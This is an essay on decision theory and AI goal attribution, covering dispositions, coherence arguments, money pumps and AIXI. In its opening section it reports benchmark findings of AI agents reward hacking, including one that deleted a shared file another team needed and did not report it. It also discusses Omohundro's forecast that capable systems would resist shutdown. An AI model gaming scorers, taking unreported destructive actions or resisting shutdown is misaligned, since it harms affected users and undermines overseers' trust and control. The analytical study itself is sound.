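# Attributing goals and dispositions to finite AI systems using idealised rational-agent models

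## Goals, dispositions and ideal agents

In decision theory, economics and artificial intelligence, an ideal agent is a modelled agent that always chooses what is best according to its own goals and beliefs, with no limit on how much it can compute. Theorists like such agents because their goals and beliefs are enough to determine their choices. Real systems such as people, chess programs and language models are finite agents, with limited memory, limited computing time and incomplete information. People still describe them in the terms used for ideal agents, such as goals, and use these descriptions to predict what they will do. Philosophers and economists have long argued about how far this is legitimate, and the question now matters to anyone deciding whether to trust an AI system with a task.

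On 1 December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan (2026) launched its "Frontier Hazard Tracker", a public set of safety tests on leading AI models. One test measures reward hacking, which means exploiting a weakness in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), Gray Swan put each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and ran each variant five times. In one example, an agent was told to free up space in a build cache that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. The share of runs in which agents cheated ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The uncertainty is considerable (for Claude Opus 5.5, at 4.1%, the confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%), so the exact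 order among the models that cheated least means little, but the gap between the lowest and highest rates is meaningful.

These are counts of past runs, but Gray Swan also draws a conclusion about runs that have not happened. On its tracker page, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, it treats cheating on low-stakes tasks as a sign of worse trouble where the stakes are higher. This inference holds only if something about the model stays the same from one setting to the next, and the natural name for that is a disposition to cheat.

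### What a disposition is

A disposition is a property of a system that consists in how it would behave under certain conditions. A fragile glass may never break, but it is fragile because it would break if someone struck it. David Lewis, in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), states the obvious way to make this exact, the simple conditional analysis, on which a thing is disposed to give response r to stimulus s if and only if it would give r if it underwent s. By that standard, an agent is disposed to cheat if, given a task with an exploitable scorer, it would exploit the scorer.

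Lewis called the analysis "Simple indeed – but false", and one of the standard counterexamples is a fragile glass wrapped in packing material. The glass does not break when struck, because the packing blocks the process that leads from the blow to the breakage without changing the glass itself. Philosophers say that the packing masks the disposition, meaning that the glass is still fragile although the conditional "if it were struck, it would break" is now false. An AI tester can produce the same effect by accident. If the tester removes an agent's write access to the scoring script, the count of altered scores falls to zero because of the file permissions, whatever the agent would do if it had access.

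Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen defend the simple conditional, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006). They reply that the wrapped glass is not disposed to break when struck, only to break *when struck without packing*, and that this longer conditional is true. Lewis instead tied dispositions to an object's intrinsic properties. On his revised analysis, the glass must have some intrinsic property which, together with the blow, would cause it to break, provided the glass kept the property for long enough. He designed this for cases where the test itself changes the object, as when a device makes a dead wire live at the moment a conductor touches it. The analysis handles the wire but not the packing, as Schlosser points out in *Lewis’ conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised* before offering his own repair.

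Whichever side is right, a claim about an AI system's disposition is incomplete without the conditions under which it applies. These conditions matter a great deal in practice. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs*, which tested Anthropic and OpenAI models in four scenarios, found the behaviour highly sensitive to variations in the prompt. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on cybersecurity tasks in which they hunt for a hidden "flag" within set limits. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports cheating rates between 7.8% and 14.1%, over 475 runs per model. These rates can't be compared with Gray Swan's because the models and tasks were different. AISI calls its rates lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss cases, and the US standards agency NIST warns that its own cheating counts are detections by a particular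 tool rather than an absolute claim about any model.

Kasirzadeh and McGeer, in *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, distinguish the strength of a disposition from its robustness, which a single percentage combines. Strength is how likely the behaviour is under the relevant conditions, and robustness is how wide a range of conditions will produce it. In their example, a dog that reliably sits when its master tells it to but ignores everyone else has a strong disposition to sit, but not a robust one. Similarly, a model with a cheating rate of 20% over 25 scenarios might cheat every time in five scenarios and never in the other twenty, or it might cheat in one run out of five in every scenario. Predicting what the first model will do on a new task requires checking whether the task resembles the five scenarios in which it cheats. The second model can be expected to cheat about a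 fifth of the time on any task of the same general kind.

### A robot that looks three moves ahead

To work out what an ideal agent would do, we need a model of its situation and its goals. Suppose a delivery robot stands in a corridor with enough battery for one delivery. A near parcel, worth 1, is two moves to its left, and a far parcel, worth 3, is five moves to its right. There is no penalty for delay, and reaching a parcel counts as delivering it.

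Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from numerical scores, would write this down as a Markov decision process. It has these parts:

- a set of states, here the robot's positions in the corridor, with the run over once it reaches a parcel;
- a set of actions, here one step left or one step right;
- a transition function P(s′ | s, a), the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s (in this corridor every step succeeds, so the probabilities are all 0 or 1);
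- a reward function R(s, a), a numerical score for each action in each state, summed over time: 1 for the step that reaches the near parcel, 3 for the step that reaches the far one and 0 for every other step.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy gives the robot's action, or the probability of each action, in each state. The planner is the procedure that turns a reward function into a policy, and it may be perfect or flawed.

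Decision theorists more often start from a utility function u, a numerical ranking of whole outcomes. In the corridor the two come to the same thing, since the total reward of a run is just the value of the parcel delivered. Where outcomes are uncertain, the ideal agent weighs each one by its probability and picks the action with the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · u(o), summed over the possible outcomes o.

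Suppose a door on the right is open with probability p, and a robot that finds it shut delivers nothing. Going right then has an expected utility of 3p, while going left guarantees a utility of 1, so an ideal agent goes right whenever p is above one third. With no door, p is 1, so the ideal agent walks five steps to the right and delivers the parcel worth 3.

The actual robot plans only three moves ahead. Before each step, it runs through all eight possible sequences of three moves, adds up the reward along each, and takes the first move of the best one (the shortest, if several tie). From the start, the two sequences that begin "left, left" reach the near parcel and score 1, while the other six score 0. So the robot goes left, plans again, goes left again and delivers the parcel worth 1. Its stored values are correct and its map shows both parcels, but it would have to search five moves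 deep, covering 32 sequences, to find the one that ends at the far parcel.

The robot's behaviour depends on where in the corridor it starts. There are six positions between the parcels. From the three on the right, the far parcel is within three moves, and the robot fetches it, as the ideal agent would. From the three on the left, it settles for the near parcel. A tester who only started the robot on the right would see it act as a perfect maximiser.

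By the simple conditional analysis, the robot at its original starting place is not disposed to fetch the more valuable parcel. One could reply that its short search horizon masks the disposition, as packing masks a glass's fragility. But removing the packing leaves the same glass, whereas a robot that searches five moves deep runs a different computation. It is therefore not obvious that the second robot's behaviour is any evidence of the first one's dispositions.

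### Three views of what having a goal is

The robot seems to have a goal, meaning an outcome or ranking of outcomes that explains and predicts its choices. What makes it true that the robot has a goal? Philosophers have developed the main answers more for belief than for goals, but the answers also apply to goals.

One answer is that whether a system has a goal depends on what it represents internally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), most contemporary philosophers of mind accept the bulk of a representational view, on which believing something means having a stored representation of it that plays the right part in reasoning and action. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* describes a counterpart for goals, called goal-directed control, in which a system represents how valuable various outcomes are and which actions lead to them, and uses both to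 choose. The delivery robot does this, though it looks only three moves ahead. Suppose a second robot has no values or map, only a list of the positions from which to go left and those from which to go right. It has the same policy but, on the representational view, no goal. Dung contrasts goal-directed control with habitual control, in which a system learns the value of actions directly and does not represent their outcomes. The representational answer is hard to apply in practice because someone has to find the representations, and a large neural network does not come with a labelled table of values.

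Dispositionalists think a robot's internal search is irrelevant to whether it has a goal. Eric Schwitzgebel (2022), in *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism*, holds that to believe there is beer in the fridge is just to be disposed to act and react as such a believer characteristically does: to go to the fridge if one wants a beer, and to be surprised if it is empty. By analogy, to have a goal is to have the matching pattern of actual and potential behaviour. The two robots share a policy, so either both have a given goal or neither does. Roderick Chisholm's objection to dispositional accounts of belief applies here too, because a goal alone doesn't determine a pattern of behaviour. Someone who believes it will rain takes an umbrella only if they want to stay dry and think umbrellas help. Similarly, a robot whose goal is the far parcel goes right only if its map puts the parcel there.

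A system's patterns of behaviour can also conflict. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that exploited bugs in scoring code but disavowed such strategies when asked. A dispositionalist has to count both the exploit and the disavowal, and the resulting mixed profile doesn't yield a single goal.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that a system has beliefs and desires when treating it as a rational agent reliably predicts its behaviour. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021) illustrates this view with a housekeeping robot. An observer can predict the robot's behaviour from its physical parts (the physical stance), from what its designers built it to do (the design stance), or by treating it as a rational agent (the intentional stance). An observer taking the intentional stance works out what the robot ought to believe given its place in the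 world and what it ought to want given its purpose, then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to further those wants. Dennett thinks the patterns that make this strategy succeed are really there in the behaviour, though an observer can pick them out only by taking this stance. But where two different attributions predict equally well, he holds that there is no further fact about which is correct. Donald Davidson and David Lewis defended related views in the 1970s, on which whether a subject has beliefs and desires depends on how a good interpreter would make sense of it.

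All three assume that the subject is at least nearly rational, because an interpreter who allowed any amount of confusion could reconcile any behaviour with any goal. In Dennett's version, one "starts with the ideal of perfect rationality and revises downward as circumstances dictate". In this view of goals, the ideal agent is therefore the default from which a finite system departs. For the delivery robot, assuming full rationality predicts the far parcel, which is wrong from half of the six starting places. Assuming that the robot plans only three moves ahead gives the right prediction from all six. The improvement came from this revision, which relied on knowing how the robot plans.

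Dung uses both the interpretive and the representational view, for different grades of goal. In the minimal sense, a system has a goal if attributing one helps to predict, understand or control it. A chess program can therefore have the goal of capturing the queen, while a pocket calculator has no goals, because attributing them adds nothing to the predictions. Goal-directed control is the more demanding grade. This division seems sensible, but the minimal grade supports only modest conclusions. The AI researcher Rohin Shah made this point in a comment on jbkjr's essay, and jbkjr agreed. If the intentional stance has predicted a system well in the circumstances observed so far, that is not by itself a reason to expect it to keep working in very different circumstances. That expectation needs further support, such as knowledge of the mechanism or of what the training process tends to produce.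 Gray Swan's inference from low stakes to high stakes needs the same kind of support.

### Two directions of inference

People use the ideal agent in two ways, and both fail for the robot. One is to predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it has a particular goal and chooses as an ideal agent would. The robot values the far parcel at 3 and the near one at 1, so we would predict that it goes right, but it goes left.

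The other inference runs from behaviour back to a goal. An observer watches the robot go left, assumes that it chose well, and concludes that it values the near parcel more. That conclusion is also false, at least if the values that count are the ones stored in its memory. Representation theorems, which prove that choices obeying certain axioms can be described as maximising expected utility, can make this inference look safer than it is. Dropping the assumption that the robot chose well does not settle what it values either, because a flawless planner that prefers whichever parcel is closest would make the same moves from all six starting places.

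Gray Swan's warning about higher stakes rests on two inferences, first back from the counted cheating to some trait that the model keeps outside the test, and then forward from that trait to tasks that nobody has run. It remains open what the trait is. OpenAI uses the term reward-seeking for a model that has learned to pursue whatever its grader rewards instead of what its designers intended. A model without that aim could cheat in just as many runs because of a habit of taking shortcuts left over from training, and there is no reason to expect the two models to behave alike without the grader.

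## From consistent choices to a utility function

Representation theorems seem to offer a route from an agent's choices to its utility function without anyone having to look inside it. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the proof of the best-known one in 1947. It concerns preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Write A ≻ B when the agent prefers A to B, and A ≽ B when it prefers A or is indifferent. Write pA + (1 − p)C for the lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. The axioms are:

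- Completeness: for any A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A (or both, if the agent is indifferent).
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Continuity: if A ≻ B ≻ C, there are probabilities p and q, strictly between 0 and 1, such that pA + (1 − p)C ≻ B ≻ qA + (1 − q)C. In other words, the agent will give up B and risk C if the chance of A is high enough, but not if it is too low.
- Independence: if A ≻ B, then pA + (1 − p)C ≻ pB + (1 − p)C for any C and any p strictly between 0 and 1. Mixing the same third possibility into both options leaves the preference as it was.

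Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

The proof shows how to construct u. The best outcome gets a utility of 1 and the worst gets 0. For any outcome in between, there is a gamble between the best and the worst that the agent likes exactly as much, and the outcome's utility is that gamble's chance of yielding the best outcome. The ideal agent in the corridor is indifferent between left and right when the door has a one-third chance of being open, so the near parcel has a utility of 1/3, the far parcel 1 and an empty-handed run 0. Multiplying these by three gives the original utilities of 1, 3 and 0. Both sets describe the same preferences, because the theorem fixes u only up to multiplication by a positive number and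 the addition of a constant.

### Paying to go in a circle

The usual argument that a real agent should satisfy the axioms is that an agent who breaks them can lose money for nothing. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, gives an example set in 1955. A new professor holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. The dean also has contract B, an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C, an assistant professorship at $6,000. The professor prefers A to B and B to C, since each step up in prestige costs only $500, but prefers C to A because C pays $1,000 more. The dean charges the professor $20 for each of three swaps: A for C, C for B, and B for A. The professor ends up with contract A again and has lost $60.

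A professor who knows that all three offers are coming can escape by working backwards from the last one. Once holding B, the professor would pay to return to A, so accepting the second swap means ending up with A again and $60 poorer. The professor does better to pay once for C and stop there.

Gustafsson fixes the pump by rearranging the offers. Suppose the dean first offers to let the professor keep A for $20. If the professor declines, the dean offers B in place of A, and if the professor declines again, C in place of A. Any acceptance is final. At the last offer, the professor would take C over A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and the professor would take B. A professor who looks ahead will therefore treat the first offer as a choice between A for $20 and B for nothing. If they prefer A even at that price, their foresight leads them to pay $20 for a contract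 they could have kept for free by refusing every offer.

### From money pumps to a forecast about AI

Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky used this kind of reasoning to predict what advanced AI would be like. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If an agent's choices do not fit the maximisation of expected utility, there are situations in which it will give up something it values for nothing in return.
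2. A sufficiently capable AI system will not do that.
3. So a sufficiently capable AI system will choose as if it were maximising expected utility.
4. Knowing this, people can predict important parts of its behaviour.

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, argued for the second step by comparing AI with markets and evolution. In both, competitors punish only the kinds of irrational behaviour they currently know how to exploit, whereas a system able to rewrite itself would look for every possible weakness and remove it. Omohundro (2008) warned that even a chess-playing robot would therefore resist being turned off and try to acquire resources, unless it was designed very carefully.

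Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, focuses on the first step. He works through several cases in which an agent with inconsistent preferences follows a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy would have served it better by its own standards. In general, according to Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, an agent must be following a dominated strategy if no consistent preference ordering fits its behaviour.

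### Preferences with gaps

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that no theorem establishes the first step. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not concern losses. Dutch book arguments, in which a bookmaker makes a guaranteed profit from someone with inconsistent probabilities, constrain beliefs, not preferences. Yudkowsky concedes that his demonstrations are informal and takes the real proof to be Abraham Wald's complete class theorem. That theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

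Completeness rules out one of the two ways of having no preference, which Thornley calls a preferential gap. Suppose the professor also has an offer from a museum and prefers neither job to the other. If the professor is indifferent, an extra $20 from either employer will make the professor prefer that employer's job. If the professor still has no preference after the extra $20, there is a preferential gap between the jobs. Completeness can look harmless because an agent that has to choose between A and B will choose something, even if it has a gap between them.

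A dean could try to exploit the gap by offering to swap the professorship for the museum job, and then the museum job for the professorship at $20 less. The professor has no preference against either swap and might make both, ending up $20 worse off, but doesn't have to. Thornley suggests never choosing an option worse than one already turned down. A professor who follows this policy can take the museum job but will then refuse the lower-paid professorship. Thornley shows that the policy blocks every money pump against incomplete preferences and never makes the agent act against a preference. His proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows what offers are coming and that it can reason backwards from them.

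Gustafsson replied that following the policy is irrational, because only the options that remain open should affect a choice, and the full-pay professorship is gone by the time of the second swap. Thornley answered that Gustafsson is describing what rationality requires, while the forecast is about what AI systems will do. A system with a good memory of its past choices could easily follow the policy, even if doing so is irrational. Thornley's argument is stronger, because a forecast needs some reason to expect that training will produce agents that ignore the options they have turned down, and a theory of rationality does not provide one.

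Rohin Shah thought that Thornley had overstated the error. Both agree that an agent with complete preferences that avoids dominated strategies must choose as an expected utility maximiser would, but Shah thought earlier writers had only left an assumption out of their informal summaries. Another reply is that Thornley's policy gradually fills in the gaps in the agent's preferences. For example, a professor who has swapped the professorship for the museum job will from then on act as if they preferred the museum job to the professorship at $20 less. Thornley accepts this, but points out that the agent acts as if its preferences were complete only after turning down a wide enough range of options, which could take a very long time or never happen.

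Capable systems with gaps in their preferences are at least easy to imagine. In John Wentworth's example, a group of subagents, such as the traders in a market, makes a change only when no member objects. When members disagree about which of two options is better, the group prefers neither.

### Sticking to a plan

The independence axiom raises a similar difficulty. Yudkowsky illustrates it with a version of the Allais paradox, in which most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference implies that u($1m) > 0.9 · u($5m). The second implies that 0.45 · u($5m) > 0.5 · u($1m), or equivalently 0.9 · u($5m) > u($1m), so no utility function satisfies both.

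To turn this into a loss, Yudkowsky imagines a switch and a coin. The player gets nothing if the coin lands heads. If it lands tails, the player gets the certain million if the switch is at A, or the 90% chance of $5 million if it is at B. Before the toss, the player faces the second pair of gambles and pays a cent to move the switch from A to B. After tails, the player faces the first pair and pays another cent to move it back.

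*On The Independence Axiom* (2026) describes two ways to avoid paying twice. A resolute chooser, in Edward McClennen's theory, picks the best overall plan and carries it out, so it pays one cent for B and then leaves the switch alone. A sophisticated chooser foresees that it would switch back, so it never pays the first cent. The essay also claims that sophisticated choosers are immune to money pumps in general, but Gustafsson's repaired pump shows that foresight doesn't protect an agent with cyclic preferences.

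Peter Hammond proved in 1988 that an agent must satisfy independence if it follows through on its plans and its choices depend only on what is still possible. Resolute choosers escape this conclusion because they break the second condition, letting outcomes that can no longer happen influence what they do. Thornley's policy escapes in the same way, so both disputes depend on whether capable AI systems will choose based only on what is still possible. Gustafsson also rejects resolute choice, again on grounds of rationality.

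Even Gustafsson finds only something close to a money pump against agents that violate continuity. Such an agent may pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of disaster, and the same penny to avoid a 1% risk or a one-in-a-million risk. That may be unwise, but the agent gets a lower risk for its penny, so there is no guaranteed loss.

### Would a capable system bother?

The philosopher Adam Bales doubts that a capable system would remove all its inconsistencies, even if they left it open to exploitation. An inconsistency does harm only if someone discovers it, wants to exploit it and can offer the right trades. Removing it also gives little protection, because fraudsters and better-informed traders can take money even from people whose preferences are consistent, so the effort might be better spent on learning how the stock market works.

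Company boards face harsh competition and still decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. Suppose Alice and Bob prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each member's preferences can be consistent, but the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Companies keep voting this way, presumably because nobody is taking their money by ordering proposals to exploit these cycles.

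Bales also sees disadvantages in becoming consistent. One is that perfect consistency across finely described situations is computationally intractable. Another arises when an AI system designs its successor. If the first system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a consistent successor must lack at least one of those preferences. If the successor prefers A to C, it will pay to get A instead of C, even though the first system considers A worse than C.

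Bales concludes that competition and training will push systems towards approximate consistency, especially where exploitation is a real danger. The proponents already allow for imperfect consistency. Omohundro expects a system to remove its irrationalities only "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources". Yudkowsky grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but adds that an inconsistency too subtle for a powerful AI to fix may also be too subtle for humans to see, so the system will look coherent to us. That could be true of a system far more capable than its observers, but it does not apply to the delivery robot, whose mistake is obvious to anyone who can see both parcels.

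### Any behaviour maximises something

We can't predict anything from the fact alone that a system chooses as if it were maximising expected utility, because some utility function fits any behaviour. Shah made this point in 2018, and AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* restates it, saying that whatever an agent has done, it could have a utility function that rates that exact history above all others.

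The construction is short. Take any policy π that gives one action in each situation, and let outcomes be whole histories, meaning everything that happens from start to finish. Define

u(h) = 1 if every action in history h is the one that π gives at that point, and u(h) = 0 otherwise.

An agent following π is certain to get a utility of 1, and no other policy can do better. A utility function of this kind exists for a robot that only twitches, and also for the professor, who may have wanted to try all three posts and thought $60 a fair price. Katja Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, published by AI Impacts, mentions an airline that boasts of having money-pumped a passenger who flew out and came home again. The passenger is not worried, because they wanted to take the trip.

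Which utility functions fit the delivery robot's choices depends on how we describe the outcomes. Suppose the robot fetches one parcel when it starts in the left half of the corridor and the other when it starts in the right half. If the only outcomes are which parcel it delivers, a utility function fits only if it values the parcels equally. If outcomes also include the number of steps taken, a utility function that ranks shorter trips higher fits all six starting places, and the robot counts as a perfect maximiser. If outcomes are whole histories, any robot counts as a perfect maximiser of some utility function.

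Gustafsson limits the outcomes by treating two of them as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. This rule may suit a theory of rational choice. But rationality allows a robot to care about the length of its trips, so we can't use the rule to tell whether this robot does.

A better reply to Shah is that some utility functions are much simpler than others, and the simple ones make risky predictions. The function built from π has the whole policy written into it, so it predicts only what somebody already put in. "Shorter trips are better" is four words long and applies to corridors that nobody has tried. Suppose the robot is in a longer corridor, four moves from the near parcel and five from the far one. A maximiser of that simple function goes left, towards the near parcel. The actual robot finds no reward in any of its eight three-move sequences, so its tie-breaking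 rule decides which way it goes. If the rule sends it right, a single trial has refuted the hypothesis that the robot maximises that function.

Bales suggests that simple utility functions might fit advanced systems because they are easier to compute with and because successful agents may generally favour simplicity. If so, the prediction comes from the goal's simplicity and content. A chess robot whose utility is the total number of games it ever wins has a reason to avoid being switched off, while an equally consistent robot whose utility function ranks histories by how promptly it obeys a shutdown order has a reason to comply. Shah concludes that coherence arguments cannot establish a danger from AI without a separate argument that AI systems will be goal-directed, though he thinks people can plausibly make one. Grace argues that coherence arguments do imply some pressure towards goal-directed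 behaviour.

### Is the utility function in the agent?

A simple utility function can fit an agent's choices even if the agent has nothing like it inside. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, observe that one can represent a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, but it is still a machine. They also imagine that a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes Moriarty's beliefs and desires but leaves his preferences, in the sense of his dispositions to choose, unchanged. Holmes now wants Irene Adler to come to harm, yet he still chooses what keeps her safe. A theorem that works from his choices will assign him the beliefs and desires he had before the blow.

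A dispositionalist might object that such a Holmes is impossible, because what a person wants is tied to what they choose. Meacham and Weisberg answer that this tie is an additional claim about psychology, which the theorem does not support. Easwaran (2014) similarly argues in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* that nothing in these theorems indicates that the probabilities constructed from an agent's preferences are its actual degrees of belief.

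Lyle Zynda showed in 2000 that the same preferences also fit rival accounts of an agent's beliefs. Suppose an agent's strength of belief, b, runs from 1 to 10 instead of from 0 to 1, so that b = 9p + 1, where p is the usual probability. Suppose also that it weights each utility by b − 1 and adds up the results, instead of maximising expected utility. Since b − 1 equals 9p, every option scores nine times its expected utility and the ranking stays the same. In the corridor with a door that is open half the time, the usual agent compares 1.5 for going right with 1 for going left. The second agent compares 13.5 with 9, so both go right. The two agents always make the same choices, but only the usual agent's beliefs obey the laws of probability.

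Zynda's rival may only put the same agent's beliefs on another scale, but other rivals assign different probabilities to events. Suppose one robot gives a probability of 0.5 that the door is open. A second gives 0.75, but cares two-thirds as much as the first about what happens if the door is open, and twice as much about what happens if it is shut. Multiplying the second robot's probabilities by these weights gives the first robot's probabilities (0.75 × 2/3 = 0.5 and 0.25 × 2 = 0.5), so the two robots rank every option alike. The standard theorems that derive probabilities from preferences pick out the first robot by assuming that the value of an outcome doesn't depend on the state of the world in which it occurs. Meacham and Weisberg point out that this assumption is arguably false of people. Choices alone can't test it here, because both robots would make the same choices.

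Real agents also break the axioms. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people reliably make the Allais choices, and Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found preference reversals that suggest violations of transitivity. Researchers now run similar tests on language models. Meacham and Weisberg point out that many people will drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer. One can always invent a utility function that fits these choices, perhaps by giving people a special love of large percentage discounts. But then utility is just whatever is left of their preferences after factoring out their beliefs, and it no longer explains anything.

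Meacham and Weisberg reject the theorem as an approximate description of people because other theories at the same level of abstraction, including Tversky and Kahneman's cumulative prospect theory, predict people's choices better. They also see no evidence for the weaker claim that *if* a person's preferences satisfied the axioms, the resulting utility function would describe what that person wants. A person could come to satisfy the axioms in many ways, and psychologists have little to say about such remote possibilities. Meacham and Weisberg compare the weaker claim to saying that perfect utilitarians would have no bodily desires. The delivery robot could also become consistent about parcels in more than one way. An engineer could extend its search to six moves, which would take it to the far parcel from every starting place, or delete the far parcel from its map, which would always take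 it to the near one.

Yudkowsky accepts that a representation need not describe anything in the agent's head. His example is Robert, a hospital administrator who spends a fixed budget to save as many lives as possible. Suppose Robert funds everything that costs less than $500,000 per life saved and rejects everything above $600,000, and no option falls in between. We can describe him as pricing a life at $510,000 or at $590,000, though he may never have thought of a number. If he is later offered a treatment at $550,000 per life saved, we would predict that he will refuse it under the first price and fund it under the second.

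## Predictions drawn from optimal agents

Predictions about Robert can start from his past decisions. Researchers have also tried to predict the behaviour of AI systems that did not exist yet. These systems had made no choices to learn from, so researchers had to rely on the assumption that they would choose perfectly. One line of work describes a single agent, AIXI, that can learn to act in a world it knows nothing about. Another examines which actions in a known world are best for most of the goals an agent could have.

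### AIXI

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, presents AIXI, which he introduced in 2000, as the optimal agent for any unknown environment that a computer could simulate. At each step AIXI takes an action a and receives a percept e, which consists of an observation and a reward r. If m is the last step of its life, its action at step t is

aₜ = arg max(aₜ) Σ(eₜ) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) [rₜ + … + rₘ] · ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ),

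where ξ is the weight AIXI gives to receiving those percepts if it takes those actions:

ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), summed over every program q that outputs e₁…eₘ when given a₁…aₘ.

The first line extends the delivery robot's search to the end of the agent's life. AIXI considers every action it could take, every percept that might follow, every action it could take after that, and so on. It adds up the rewards along each path, weights them by ξ, and takes the first action of the best plan.

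The second line takes the place of knowledge of the environment. Every program q that could have produced the agent's experience so far counts as a hypothesis about the world. The program's length in bits is ℓ(q), and each extra bit halves the program's weight. Hutter traces this to two old principles: Epicurus's advice to keep every theory that fits the evidence, and Ockham's preference for the simplest.

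Suppose AIXI controls the delivery robot for a single delivery, and only two programs fit what it has seen. Going right earns 3 in the first program, which is 10 bits long, and nothing in the second, which is 12 bits long. Going left earns 1 in both. (Real programs would be much longer, but only the difference in length matters.) AIXI gives the shorter program four times the weight of the longer one, so going right is worth 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 and going left is worth 1, and it goes right.

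Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer can calculate ξ. Some programs run for ever without producing the next percept, and no general procedure can identify them all. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that computable policies can still score arbitrarily close to AIXI. For example, a policy could store AIXI's first thousand actions in a table and then do anything, provided that later rewards count for very little, but someone would first have to find out what those actions are. Cruder approximations exist, and Hutter reports that one learned to play tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker without being given the rules.

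### How the choice of machine changes AIXI's behaviour

The length of a program depends on its language, which for AIXI is set by the choice of universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. This choice hardly matters for pure prediction. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), if a predictor uses the same length-based weights to guess a computable sequence of bits, switching to another machine changes its number of errors by at most a constant. AIXI has no such guarantee, because an agent's observations depend on its actions.

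Suppose that on another machine, the program in which going right earns 3 takes 14 bits, and the program in which it earns nothing takes 10. The second program then has sixteen times the weight of the first. The expected reward for going right is 3/17, or about 0.18, so AIXI goes left and collects a reward of 1. Both programs predicted that reward, so AIXI learns nothing about the far parcel.

With many deliveries ahead of it, AIXI might go right once to find out what happens. Leike and Hutter construct a set of starting weights, the "dogmatic prior", that prevents this exploration. For any computable policy π, they define an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows π but gives it zero reward forever after its first departure. The dogmatic prior gives this environment a weight of ½ and the normal mixture a weight of ε/2, for some small ε. The two make the same predictions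 as long as the agent follows π, so nothing it experiences while doing so can change their relative weights. If ε is 0.01, the agent remains about 99% sure that departing from π would end all reward. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, departing is worth less than 0.01, so AIXI keeps following π as long as it expects π to earn more than 0.01 on average.

π can be a very bad policy. In a task that pays 1 for each correctly predicted bit, it could be a policy that gets only every third bit right. AIXI would then do worse than someone tossing a coin. As Rohin Shah pointed out, any policy maximises some utility function. In this case the rewards are quite ordinary, and it is the agent's beliefs that have the policy built into them.

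Hutter writes that AIXI could be called the most intelligent agent, by a measure that averages an agent's rewards over all computable environments and gives simple ones more weight. This measure also depends on a choice of machine. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI can score close to zero if the measure uses a different machine from the agent, and that a policy of doing nothing scores close to the maximum on some machines. They conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory".

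Leike and Hutter agree that these machines should count as unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory general definition of a natural one. One possible remedy is to make the agent explore more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its weight, and acts as if it were true. Another agent, BayesExp, eventually approaches optimal performance, on average over time, whichever machine it uses, but it has to take exploratory actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Defenders of AIXI therefore regard its reluctance to try things it believes to be disastrous as reasonable. That seems right, but it means that we can't predict what AIXI will do without knowing its initial beliefs.

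### An agent outside its world

AIXI also cannot represent itself as part of its environment, because it considers only computable environments and is itself uncomputable. Even time-limited versions leave themselves out of the hypotheses they consider. Real systems are part of their environments, and the study of such agents is called embedded agency.

In the standard illustration, a robot running an approximation of AIXI might drop an anvil on its own computer, because none of its hypotheses connects that computer with its choices. It could still expect its percepts to stop. Leike and Hutter allow environments that end, and mention the agent's death as one way to interpret this. But the robot has no hypothesis in which its percepts stop because the anvil has destroyed the computer that makes its choices. A 2016 supplement on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's research, published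 by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, notes the related gap that AIXI does not apply to reflective reasoning, in which a system reasons about its own computations.

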